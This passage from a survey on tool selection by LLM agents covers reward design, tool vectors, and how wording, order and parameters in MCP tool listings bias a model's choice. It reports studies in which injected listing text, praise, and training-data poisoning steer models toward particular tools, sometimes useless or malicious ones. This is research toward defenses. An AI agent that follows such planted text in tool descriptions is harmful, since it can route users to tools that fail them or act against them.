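The other option is to reward the finished task, however the model completed it. This allows for substitute tools but gives little information about individual calls. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that all the steps share one reward, so training also reinforces needless calls whenever the task succeeds. When the task fails, it may be unclear which decision was at fault. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) summarizes ToolRL as finding that this kind of reward alone gives too little information to improve tool choices.

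*VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) compares the answers a system gives to a question about an image with and without a tool. The reward is positive if the answer with the tool is right, zero if both answers are wrong, and negative if the tool turns a right answer into a wrong one. This resembles Toolformer's test, but it checks whether the answer is correct instead of whether the text is easier to predict. *ToolSearcher* (2026) trains a model to search a catalogue of tools and then select from the results. It rewards the selection only if the search found all the right tools, so that the model doesn't learn to guess names it remembers from training.

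Scoring each step separately can also penalize the wrong step. Suppose the shop's agent misreads order 4471 as 4417, looks up the wrong order and is then refused a refund. The error message appears at `issue_refund`, but the mistake was in the earlier call. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) assign the penalty to the decisions responsible for an error and count a shared consequence only once. Their method scored highest on five of six benchmarks at both model sizes they tried.

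In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) reward a model for completed work on a large scale. They built 8,172 MCP servers with 64,755 tools from public documentation and business requirements, and then 11,884 long tasks, each typically made up of about 20 smaller ones. Their code checks what the tools returned and how the databases or files changed, so the model doesn't have to follow a set sequence of calls.

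The models first imitated solutions by Kimi K3, a stronger model, and then learned by reinforcement. For each small task, the model makes several attempts from identical copies of the databases. An attempt gets $r = 1$ if it completes the small task and 0 if it doesn't, and training uses the difference from the group's average:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a score of about 1.73 and the others get about -0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

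The researchers compared rewarding each small task with rewarding average completion over the whole run. On $\tau^2$-Bench, which tests agents in conversations about retail, airline and telecom service, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.04% after imitation alone. Rewarding the whole run lowered the score to 63.20%, while rewarding each small task raised it to 67.63%. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. However, rewarding each small task requires work that software can divide, check and restart halfway through.

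The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the standard Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used test of function calling, scoring 47.75% against 35.4%. But it did worse on BFCL's two sets of single requests, scoring 77.9% against 90.2% on one and 69.5% against 80.9% on the other. Training on long tasks evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will choose tools better on short ones.

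A reward for completed work is also only as reliable as the tools and the checker. If a tool is broken, training can penalize a model for a correct call. Mao and colleagues therefore compared their checker's scores with those of a separate language model, and used only 1,954 of 5,000 candidate tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Small models that specialize in selection

A developer could also train a small model just to select tools and leave the rest to another model. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (October 2026). The model splits a request into steps. For each step, a keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools, and the model picks one.

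Each stage has its own reward. A plan is good if the search finds every correct tool near the top of some step's results, and no step is superfluous. If the plan has $n$ steps, $m$ of which find a different correct tool, and the request needs $N$ tools, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\rho_i}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the position of the correct tool in the search results. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two. For example, suppose a request needs a flight tool and a hotel tool, and the model writes three steps. One finds the flight tool in first place, another finds the hotel tool in fourth place, and the last finds nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, and the reward is about 0.65. For the selection stage, the reward is 1 if the model picks the correct tool and 0 otherwise.

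The researchers trained the models on one part of ToolBench, the dataset from *ToolLLM*, and then tried them on other catalogues without further training. A selection counted only if it contained exactly the right tools. The comparison model, Llama-4-Maverick, has 402 billion parameters, and the table gives its best result from several ways of prompting it:

| Catalogue | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-4-Maverick |
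|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (used in training) | 20.5% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Even the smallest trained model scored 37.6% on the training catalogue. Most of the improvement on that catalogue came from imitating examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.5% to 36.2%. Reinforcement learning added the rest.

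What the models learned carries over to new tools, except on TaskBench, where Llama-4-Maverick did better when it could search freely without first splitting up the request. Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning needs some knowledge of the domain. Llama-4-Maverick is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, since Meta released it in April 2025 and much stronger models are now available.

41.5% looks poor in absolute terms, but the scoring is strict. A selection counts as wrong if it misses one tool, includes an extra one, or uses a substitute that would have worked just as well.

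### Tool vectors

These experiments measure how often a trained model picks the right tool, but they don't show what the network uses to tell tools apart. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* looks for this in the hidden states of existing open models.

The researchers gave each model a list of tools and a request, and opened the tool call for it, so that the next thing it would write was a tool's name. They recorded the hidden state at that point for two or three requests that needed the same tool, and averaged them. The result is that tool's vector:

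$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{(j)}$$

To predict which tool a new request needs, one finds the vector closest to its hidden state, using the cosine from the previous section. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, one adds a multiple of the difference between their vectors to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_b - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_a)$$

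For example, with the request "What is the weather in Tokyo?", steering Gemma 3 4B from the weather tool to the search tool made it write a search call with the query "weather in Tokyo". The arguments changed to suit the new tool, but they adapted about as well when the researchers wrote the new tool's name into the prompt, so the change isn't evidence of anything special about the vectors.

The main experiment tested eight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on the 210 ordered pairs that 15 tools make. Depending on the model, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time.

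A switch rate of 78% is close to the most this setup allows. Four of the tools have names that begin with `get`, and the researchers changed only the network's last layer while it processed the end of the prompt, which affects only the first token the model writes. When they steered from `get_weather` towards `get_news`, the model still wrote `get` and then finished with `_weather`. At most 165 of the 210 pairs can switch, and the three best models switched in 161 to 163. When the researchers renamed the tools so that each began with a different token, the number of switches for Gemma 3 4B rose from 119 to 187.

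Steering failed on some pairs of tools that do nearly the same thing. It never switched a call from `send_email` to `send_message` on any of the three models tested, though each model had only four trials. The vectors for those two tools point in almost the same direction, so subtracting one from the other leaves little to steer with. On a larger set of similar tools, steering switched 64% to 68% of calls, and it worked less often the closer the two vectors were.

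Steering worked less well on real APIs. The test used 15 APIs from ToolBench, three in each of five domains such as finance. On Gemma 3 4B, steering moved the call to the right domain in 29 of 30 pairs but to the right API in only 12. Vectors averaged over a whole domain succeeded and failed on exactly the same pairs, so the information specific to each API made no difference. Steering between two APIs in the same domain never worked. This may be partly due to the method, because the three APIs in each domain share a first token. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the network represents them as different tools.

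### Do the vectors only capture the topic or the first word?

A request about the weather and a request about music differ in topic, so their hidden states would differ even if the model had no tools. Predicting the right tool from hidden states therefore doesn't by itself show that the model distinguishes between tools. A small text encoder given only the request, and no list of tools, identified the right tool 81% of the time on BFCL. Predictions from the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models were right 53% to 74% of the time.

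The evidence from steering is better, because topic can't easily explain two of the results. On a set of airline tools, which all share one topic, steering still switched 52% of calls on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen 3 4B. In another test, the researchers shuffled the names among the functions, so a tool's name no longer matched its job. In five of seven models, steering followed the name printed in the list rather than the one a reader would expect.

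The other possibility is that the vectors just make the first token of a tool's name more likely. To test this, the researchers built a direction from the weights that the network uses to score those first tokens. They compared it with the tool vectors, and also tried the tool vectors with that direction removed. The numbers are switched pairs out of 210, or out of 198 for the first-token direction, which doesn't exist for pairs of `get` tools:

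| Model and layer | Tool vectors | First-token direction | Tool vectors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 22 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 136 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 49 | 113 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 165 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 9 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 159 | 0 |

The skeptical explanation is right at the last layer, because the tool vectors do nothing there once the first-token part is removed. In the middle layers, removing that part hardly matters. The researchers picked the middle layers where the tool vectors had the biggest advantage, which exaggerates the contrast, but the vectors still had an advantage at the same layers with other requests.

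These models therefore seem to have partly selected a tool before they select the word for it. This early selection may be fairly general, perhaps "send something to someone" rather than "send an email".

### A warning before a wrong call

Tool vectors can also help predict mistakes. A call is probably right if the request's hidden state is much closer to one tool's vector than to any other, and more likely to be wrong if it is about equally close to two. In a small test of 30 requests on Gemma 3 4B, the nearest vector belonged to the wrong tool for only one request, which also had the smallest difference in closeness between its two nearest vectors. That request was to schedule something, but its hidden state was closest to the vector for taking notes.

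On BFCL, the gap predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. It was a better predictor than the model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name on three of the four, and it takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to compute. Comparing the probabilities of the tools' full names worked about as well but took much longer.

This is still a weak warning sign. Gemma 3 12B had the best AUROC, 0.78, and it picked the wrong tool in only 13 of 496 calls. On average, a wrong call would look less suspicious than about 106 of the correct ones. With so few errors, the researchers didn't propose a cutoff for flagging a call. The gap also doesn't cover arguments, so it wouldn't catch a call to the right refund tool with the wrong order number.

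A developer who runs an open model could use the gap to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Using the nearest vector to override the model's choice would be riskier. When the researchers tried that on twenty airline tasks with five models, the change in success rate ranged from a gain of 5 percentage points to a loss of 30.

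## Can the wording and order of listings change the choice?

When a developer writes every listing, as in the shop's refund agent, a badly worded one mostly harms the developer's own product. With MCP, the listings may come from strangers, because anyone can publish a server and describe its tools however they like. Wang and colleagues report that there are already more than ten thousand public servers. Some do the same job, so the model has little to choose by except what their providers wrote. Providers can therefore influence the choice through their wording, and they have a reason to, since they may earn money from each call.

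### Two copies of one tool

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues tested whether wording matters by offering models two copies of the same tool, taken from BFCL. They edited the description of one copy, left the other alone, and ran each pair in both orders so that list position wouldn't favor either.

Faghih and colleagues edited one of two copies of a tool's listing, adding a sentence that said the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". This sentence alone could make a model use the edited copy about seven times as often as the original. When they combined several edits, including a claim about maintenance and some usage examples, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited copy more than ten times as often. If every request leads to one call, a ratio of ten to one gives the edited copy 91% of the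 calls.

A sentence that tells the model when to call a tool is close to an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. It's less obvious that ordinary advertising would work.

### How much is praise worth?

*Advertising to Agents* (Haochuan Wang, 2026) tested praise that contains no checkable information. Each trial gave a model one request and two listings, and the model had to call exactly one of the tools. Both descriptions gave the same account of what the tool does, and one added praise. Neutral filler kept the lengths similar, and every pair appeared in both orders.

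Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the main data, which researchers call preregistration. It makes it harder to go looking for a pattern afterwards and present it as a prediction. The preregistered trials used only two models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, both small. Nano ran on 11 kinds of task, such as weather forecasts and sending email, and mini on three of them. The table shows how many percentage points each addition added to a tool's share of the picks:

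| Added to the description | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative: "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity: "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority: "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised results: "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A specification: "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

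With all four kinds, nano picked the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%. This effect is roughly as large as the tenfold effect in the earlier study.

The specification, a grid resolution of 9 km, did about as well as a single superlative. This is discouraging for honest providers, but it makes some sense. A user could check the resolution, but the model has only the listing and can't verify either claim before it makes the call.

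Wang also set aside three kinds of task and ran them once, after freezing the analysis. All four kinds of praise together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to detect effects below about 16 points. Two raters still had to confirm that none of the praise phrases made a factual claim, although keeping every phrase gave the same verdicts.

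The evidence on larger models is weaker. In earlier trials that were not preregistered, Wang compared a neutral description with a sales-heavy one on five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy version 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 95% of the time, with the other three models in between. But the sales-heavy version was also longer and included capability words such as "fastest", and Wang had picked the tasks because earlier runs showed large effects on them. The trials therefore indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

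### Can praise sell a tool that doesn't work?

If two tools are equally good, a biased choice between them deprives one provider of a call but doesn't harm the user. The user is harmed when praise in a listing leads the agent to pick the wrong tool, so Wang ran trials in which the praised tool couldn't do the job.

In some of them, the tool had the wrong coverage. For example, the user asked for a forecast for Nairobi, and the praised tool covered only the United States. Neither model ever picked such a tool, with or without praise. In others, the tool had a numeric limit that was too small for the request. Here, stacked praise raised nano's picks of the useless tool from 16% to 51%:

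| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Nano picks the praised tool without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Invite 40 people to a meeting | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |

Mini ran on two of these tasks. Praise in the listings never led it to pick the wrong tool in the meeting task, but it picked the wrong tool 43% of the time in the search task.

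The worst results came where the comparison was harder because the units differed or the shortfall was small. That difficulty is a plausible explanation, but there were too few tasks to confirm it. Wang also split the limits into coverage and numbers only after seeing the data. The preregistered test pooled both kinds of limit and found an increase of 13 points for nano and 14 for mini. Wang's preset rule also required two kinds of praise to have a clear effect on their own. Under that rule, the result counted as support for mini but not for nano.

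Praise hardly helped tools that asked for unnecessary personal data, adding at most three points. However, the request in those trials stated that no personal data was needed, which a real user probably wouldn't think to mention.

### The first tool on the list

Wang's preregistered trials also included pairs of identical listings. Both models chose the top tool in about 86% of calls, 72 percentage points more than the one below it. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found a stronger preference for the first tool in five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, which Wang also tested. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, every model picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

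A model can favor different list positions in different setups, so a developer can't assume that a preference seen in one will carry over to another. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. In the order-placing trials of Li and colleagues, the same model picked the first tool every time unless the parameters differed. The reason for the difference is unclear, since the two studies used different tasks and Wang forced the model to make a call while Li and colleagues didn't.

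Order mostly matters when the tools suit the request equally well. Nano's 72-point gap shrank to 47 points when the listings were equivalent but worded differently, and to zero when one tool had the wrong coverage. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that models with at least 4 billion parameters nearly always picked the right tool from a list of 15 that did different jobs, whatever its position. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools, one of which could also copy in another recipient. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly picked whichever tool came first. When it asked for one, all five models picked the tool that could send a copy in every valid trial, even when it came second.

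One result doesn't fit this account, and Wang doesn't explain it. When the praised tool had too small a numeric limit, nano favored the second position by 71 points, so it found the right tool far more often when that tool was listed second.

### Real APIs compete

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied listings written by real providers. They sorted APIs from RapidAPI into ten groups of five, where all five could do the same job, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each API came first once.

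Their measure of bias is the distance between a model's picks and an even split. If API $i$ gets a share $P_i$ of the calls and there are $K$ APIs, the bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Suppose one API gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each. Then $\delta = \frac{1}{2}(0.4 + 4 \times 0.1) = 0.4$, so 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even. The researchers computed $\delta$ once for the APIs and once for the positions in the list. Across seven models, API bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 and position bias from 0.17 to 0.50.

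Groups with high API bias tended to have low position bias, and vice versa. This is partly a result of how the biases are calculated. A model that always picks the same API, whichever of the five positions it is in, has an API bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0. Always picking the first API listed reverses those scores. But the pattern also fits the idea that position matters most when no API stands out.

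Most of the models favored the same APIs. To find out why, Blankenstein and colleagues compared each API's share of calls with seven of its features. The best predictor was how similar the API's description was to the requests, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. The number of promotional words, such as "efficient" and "robust", had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.13.

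Even the best predictor is weak, since all seven features together explained only 14% to 39% of the variation in calls, depending on the model. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs reversed their popularity in one group but barely changed it in another.

### How can praise matter so much in one study and so little in the other?

The difference between *Advertising to Agents* and *BiasBusters* comes mostly from what each study held constant. Wang's two tools did the same thing, and their descriptions explained it the same way, so neither matched the request much better and almost nothing besides praise could affect the choice. Real APIs differ in their names, descriptions and parameters all at once, so an effect of praise would have to be detectable despite those differences.

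*BiasBusters* also measured praise crudely, by counting promotional words. A single "robust" is weaker than four sentences of advertising, and if few of the providers wrote much advertising, the study had little strong praise to test. The comparison covered only 50 APIs. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about -0.16 and 0.39, so a moderate effect is still possible. The models also wrote brief reasoning before each choice, which may have made them less susceptible to praise.

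Both results can therefore be right. Praise can change the choice between two otherwise equal listings and still explain little about which providers get the most calls. It could matter more if providers copy one another's descriptions until praise is the main difference between them.

### A preference from training

Models may also choose an API because it appeared often in their training text. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection API. Another model had generated the text in many styles, including blog posts and troubleshooting guides, all repeating the API's name and description.

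Before this training, Qwen3-8B picked the API from a group of five 0.6% of the time. Afterwards it picked it 12.8% of the time, with most of the change coming in the first third of the training. That is about a twentyfold increase, but still below the 20% that an even split would give. The experiment covered only one API and one small model, but it suggests that well-known providers have an advantage that neither a newcomer nor a registry can remove by rewriting listings.

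### Parameters influence the choice too

Parameters are there to tell the model how to make a call, so one might expect them to matter only after the model has picked a tool. Li and colleagues found that they often mattered more than the description. They started from a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, in which 169 tools with the name `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. They then built tools that differed in just one part of the listing and estimated the effect of each change with

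$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has one version of the listing and 0 if it has the other, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's position in the list. Switching a tool's listing from the version coded 0 to the version coded 1 multiplies its odds against a rival in the same position by $e^\beta$.

For example, a tool that proposes changes to a code repository could take the repository's owner and name in two separate fields or in one. With GPT-5.4 mini, $\beta$ was 3.82 in favor of separate fields when the request gave the two separately, which multiplies the odds of choosing that version by about 46. When the request gave them as a single path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, $\beta$ fell to 1.95 and the multiplier to 7. Qwen3.7-Plus switched to preferring the single field for the same request format. So the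 models seem to compare the parameters with the request before they choose.

Parameter names can also make agents less likely to choose a tool. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id`, the rate at which agents chose it over an otherwise identical rival fell to between 1% and 10%. With the name `receiver`, the rate was 35% to 51%. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests a customer number, while the request contained an email address. Adding a description of the field removed the drop, so a provider with an awkward parameter name can fix the problem with one line.

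*BiasBusters* found that changing parameters had the least effect, but it scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, not their names. The two studies agree more about the rest of the listing. Both found that descriptions affect the choice more reliably than tool names do. In the study by Li and colleagues, wherever a fuller description had a clear effect, it made the model more likely to pick the tool.

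### Most descriptions are poor

Providers have good reason to write better descriptions, even if they never praise their tools. When Wang and colleagues put five equivalent MCP servers in competition, the one whose description met their quality standard won 72% of the picks, compared with 20% by chance. But in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers.

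Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria: purpose, when to use the tool, limitations, parameters, length, and any examples. An average below 3 on any criterion counted as a defect. This standard is strict and partly restates Anthropic's own advice on writing descriptions, but many tools failed on basic matters. About 90% didn't state their limitations properly, and 56% didn't explain their purpose clearly. PayPal's description of its `create_invoice` tool was just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Servers run by companies did no better than those run by volunteers.

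The researchers then had GPT-4.1-mini write fuller descriptions, adding examples and limitations from real runs of the tools. They tested these on 231 tasks in areas such as finance, maps and web search:

| Model | Success, original descriptions | Success, fuller descriptions | Average steps, original | Average steps, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
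| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Fuller descriptions raised success by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps by a median of 67.46%. Success fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area, by as much as 9 points for GLM-4.5 on web search.

Part of the increase in steps may come from the experimental setup. For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the original results from an earlier study, because repeating those runs would have cost too much, and they used a different web search server from that study. Only Qwen3-Next-80B ran with both sets of descriptions in the same experiment. With the new descriptions, it succeeded more often and took fewer steps on average. To save space, those descriptions covered only the tool's purpose, when to use it, and its limitations.

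This may be the most useful result for people who write listings, because long listings cost more. The researchers also found that leaving out the examples caused no statistically significant loss for any model or subject. No single combination of the other parts was best in every case.

### What could registries and developers do?

Asking providers to stop praising their tools is unlikely to work. Suppose two tools are equally good, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of getting the call by $\kappa$. If only one provider uses praise, its share is

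$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 1}$$

Wang estimates $\kappa$ at about 10 for GPT-5.4-mini, which gives a share of 91%. A provider can therefore go from 50% to 91% by adding praise if its rival uses none, and from 9% to 50% if its rival already uses it. Adding praise increases a provider's share in both cases, so both providers do it and end up with 50% each, the same as if neither had. A registry, a public directory where agents or developers find tools, can change this by controlling what the model reads.

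A registry can show capabilities and limits in separate fields, such as "maximum recipients: 500", instead of sentences. In Wang's preregistered trials with numeric limits, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when both tools had ordinary descriptions and the weaker tool's included praise. That rose to 88% with fields and no sales text, and to 75% with fields and sales text together, so hiding the sales text accounted for about a third of the gain. With ordinary descriptions and no praise, nano chose the capable tool 84% of the time, which means the fields helped mainly by making praise less effective. For mini, only hiding the sales text made a difference.

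This seems the best supported of the remedies, and people could still read the advertising when they browse the registry themselves. But somebody has to check the fields, because a provider that would exaggerate in its advertising could also enter false numbers. Wang didn't test verification.

Labels and warnings are easier to add but less dependable. In the exploratory trials, a "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 points in four of five models and by 3 in DeepSeek-V3, but most of the models still preferred that tool. A warning in the developer's instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the difference was 12 points. These trials covered three kinds of task, so even the larger effects are uncertain.

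Listing tools in random order would prevent one provider from getting most of the calls just because of its place in the list. Wang recommends this but didn't test it as a remedy. Shuffling makes the competition fairer but doesn't improve any single choice, since the model still picks whichever tool is listed first. It's better to shuffle once per conversation, because changing the order midway would lose the discount for repeated prompts.

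Blankenstein and colleagues take the final choice away from the model. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and code picks one of them at random. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools Qwen3-14B listed were suitable, and it listed 89% of the suitable ones. With this filter, GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias fell from 0.38 to 0.09.

An even split is a sensible goal if the tools are interchangeable. But one weather service may be slower or less accurate than another, and picking at random sends it just as many users. A registry that measured how well each tool works could do better than chance, though it would have to keep the measurements up to date.

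Attackers can use the same weaknesses. Researchers have shown that carefully written descriptions can get models to choose malicious tools, and some of these descriptions have defeated existing defenses. Hiding sales text or shuffling the list doesn't establish whether a tool is safe. The simplest protection is for the developer to include only one tool for each job, from a provider she has checked. The wording then has much less influence on the choice, because she has already chosen the provider.

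## What changes when there are hundreds of tools?

The shop's refund agent had four tools, and their listings fit easily in its prompt. A company that connects an agent to a few dozen MCP servers can end up with hundreds or thousands of tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) reports an experiment in which the listings for 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens on every turn, or roughly 235 per tool. At that rate, 2,000 tools would need about 470,000 tokens, and the runtime resends the listings each time the model has to read a new result. When Rai tried 2,000 tools, the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window, and the agent completed none of its tasks.

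Many listings are longer than that. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) describes five popular servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's tools average around 740 tokens each and Slack's around 1,900. A listing's length also depends on the model, because models split text into tokens differently. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that 120 of Alibaba Cloud's networking tools took between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens. By their measurements, Gemini 3 Flash could fit at most 774 such tools in its million-token window, and one of Alibaba's security services has more than 921.

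Because repeated text is discounted, the bill grows more slowly than the token count. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for gpt-5.6-luna. At those prices, reading 470,000 tokens of listings 20 times would cost $1.88 without the discount and about $0.27 with it. But the discount doesn't free any space in the context window.

### Does a longer list make the model choose worse?

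Cost aside, a model might pick the wrong tool more often when it has more to pick from. Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested this in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, using a workplace assistant's catalogue of 584 tools in 110 bundles. Each bundle, which the paper calls an "agent", is a set of related tools, such as those for Gmail. They began with ten bundles, or about 51 tools, and added more until they reached the full catalogue. The model had to pick tools for a request in a single step, without running them.

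Requests that named a tool, such as "send a Gmail", were easy at every size. The researchers therefore concentrated on requests that only describe a need, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". These can have several valid answers, since the catalogue contains both Gmail and Outlook, so the researchers scored them with F1. This measure combines precision, the share of the model's picks that are valid, with recall, the share of the valid tools that it picked:

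$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If Gmail and Outlook are both valid and the model picks only Gmail, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. If it picks Gmail and a calendar tool, precision and recall are both 1/2, and F1 falls to 0.5.

GPT-5.4's average F1 fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with 584. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 23 and 20 points.

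Some of this decline comes from how F1 is calculated. As the catalogue grew, the average number of valid tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2. Somebody who wants to send one email needs only one of them, but a model that picks a single valid tool gets an F1 of 1 when one tool is valid, 0.67 when two are and 0.5 when three are. F1 would therefore have fallen even if the model's choices had stayed as good. Having more valid tools doesn't lower precision in this way, so the drop in precision from 68.1% to 60.2% is better evidence that GPT-5.4 made worse choices. The larger drop in recall, from 55.2% to 37.3%, is harder to interpret.

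### Finding the right tool and recognizing it

The usual remedy is shortlisting, which cuts the catalogue down to a small candidate set before the model chooses. Gillespie and Perry mainly did this with embeddings:

1. In advance, an embedding model turns each tool's listing into a list of numbers.
2. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into numbers too.
3. Software compares the request with every listing and keeps the 20 closest.
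4. The main model reads those 20 listings and picks from them.

If $\mathbf{e}$ stands for the embedding of a text, the candidate set for a request $x$ is

$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \text{the } k \text{ tools with the highest } \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(x), \mathbf{e}(\mathcal{M}_i)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the listing of tool $i$ and here $k = 20$. Unlike HuggingGPT's ranking by downloads, this shortlist depends on what the user asked for. The developer chooses the embedding model and $k$, software chooses the candidates, and the main model makes the final pick. The search takes about 50 milliseconds, and anything from 10 to 50 candidates worked about equally well.

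When software first narrowed the full catalogue to a shortlist, GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 42.1% to 52.5%, and the share of requests for which it picked at least one valid tool rose from 69% to 80%. Its precision, the share of its picks that were valid, was 72.5%. That was almost the same as the 73.7% it reached with a shortlist drawn from 51 tools, about a tenth of the full catalogue.

Shortlisting helped largely by removing general-purpose tools. The catalogue always included a general assistant, a web search and a search of the company's documents, and models tended to pick these for requests that a more specific tool should have handled. GPT-5.4 made this mistake in 19% of its picks from the full catalogue and 4% of its picks from the shortlist. It mixed up two tools of the same kind in only about 3% of picks either way, though many such mix-ups wouldn't count as errors because both tools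 were valid.

Gillespie and Perry tested how much a perfect shortlist would help by making lists of 20 that contained every valid tool, plus random others. With these "oracle" lists, F1 was 79.0% for the smallest catalogue and 68.8% for the largest. The real shortlist scored 52.5% on the largest catalogue, and they attribute the 16-point difference to failures to find the right tools. They attribute much of the fall from 79.0% to 68.8% to confusion among tools, since the oracle lists always contained the right ones, but they note that the growing number of valid tools also contributed.

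The test may not separate the two problems this well. A real search fills the list with tools that resemble the right one, and these are harder to rule out than random ones. The embedding search missed every valid tool on only 9% of requests. If those requests would otherwise have had the average score of 68.8%, the misses explain about 6 of the 16 points. Shortlists with only some of the valid tools explain some of the rest, but part is probably confusion between similar tools. A better test would have put the valid tools in a list with the most similar invalid ones.

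The researchers also checked their results on 1,435 requests from real users, with three linguists judging which tools were valid. GPT-5.4's F1 on the full catalogue was 27.9% without a shortlist and 44.4% with one, an even bigger gain than before. Real requests are harder, partly because they contain misspellings and fragments, and even with the shortlist only 60% of them got a valid tool. Shortlisting helped less in another check, which used 731 of the artificial requests whose target tools were in the catalogue at every size. It raised F1 on the full catalogue by just 3.1 points, from 43.3% to 46.4%.

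### Is the problem the number of tools or their overlap?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a quite different result in *GATEWAYBENCH*, which tested MCP gateways. These sit between an agent and many MCP servers and offer all the servers' tools at one address. In a small early test with GPT-5.1, they increased the number of irrelevant tools from 158 to 358. With a gateway that put every listing in the prompt, the agent's success rate went from 52.3% to 54.0%. With one that made the model search for tools, it went from 44.7% to 43.7%. With a third, it fell from 34.7% to 23.3%, but GPT-5.1 had trouble operating that gateway even with few tools.

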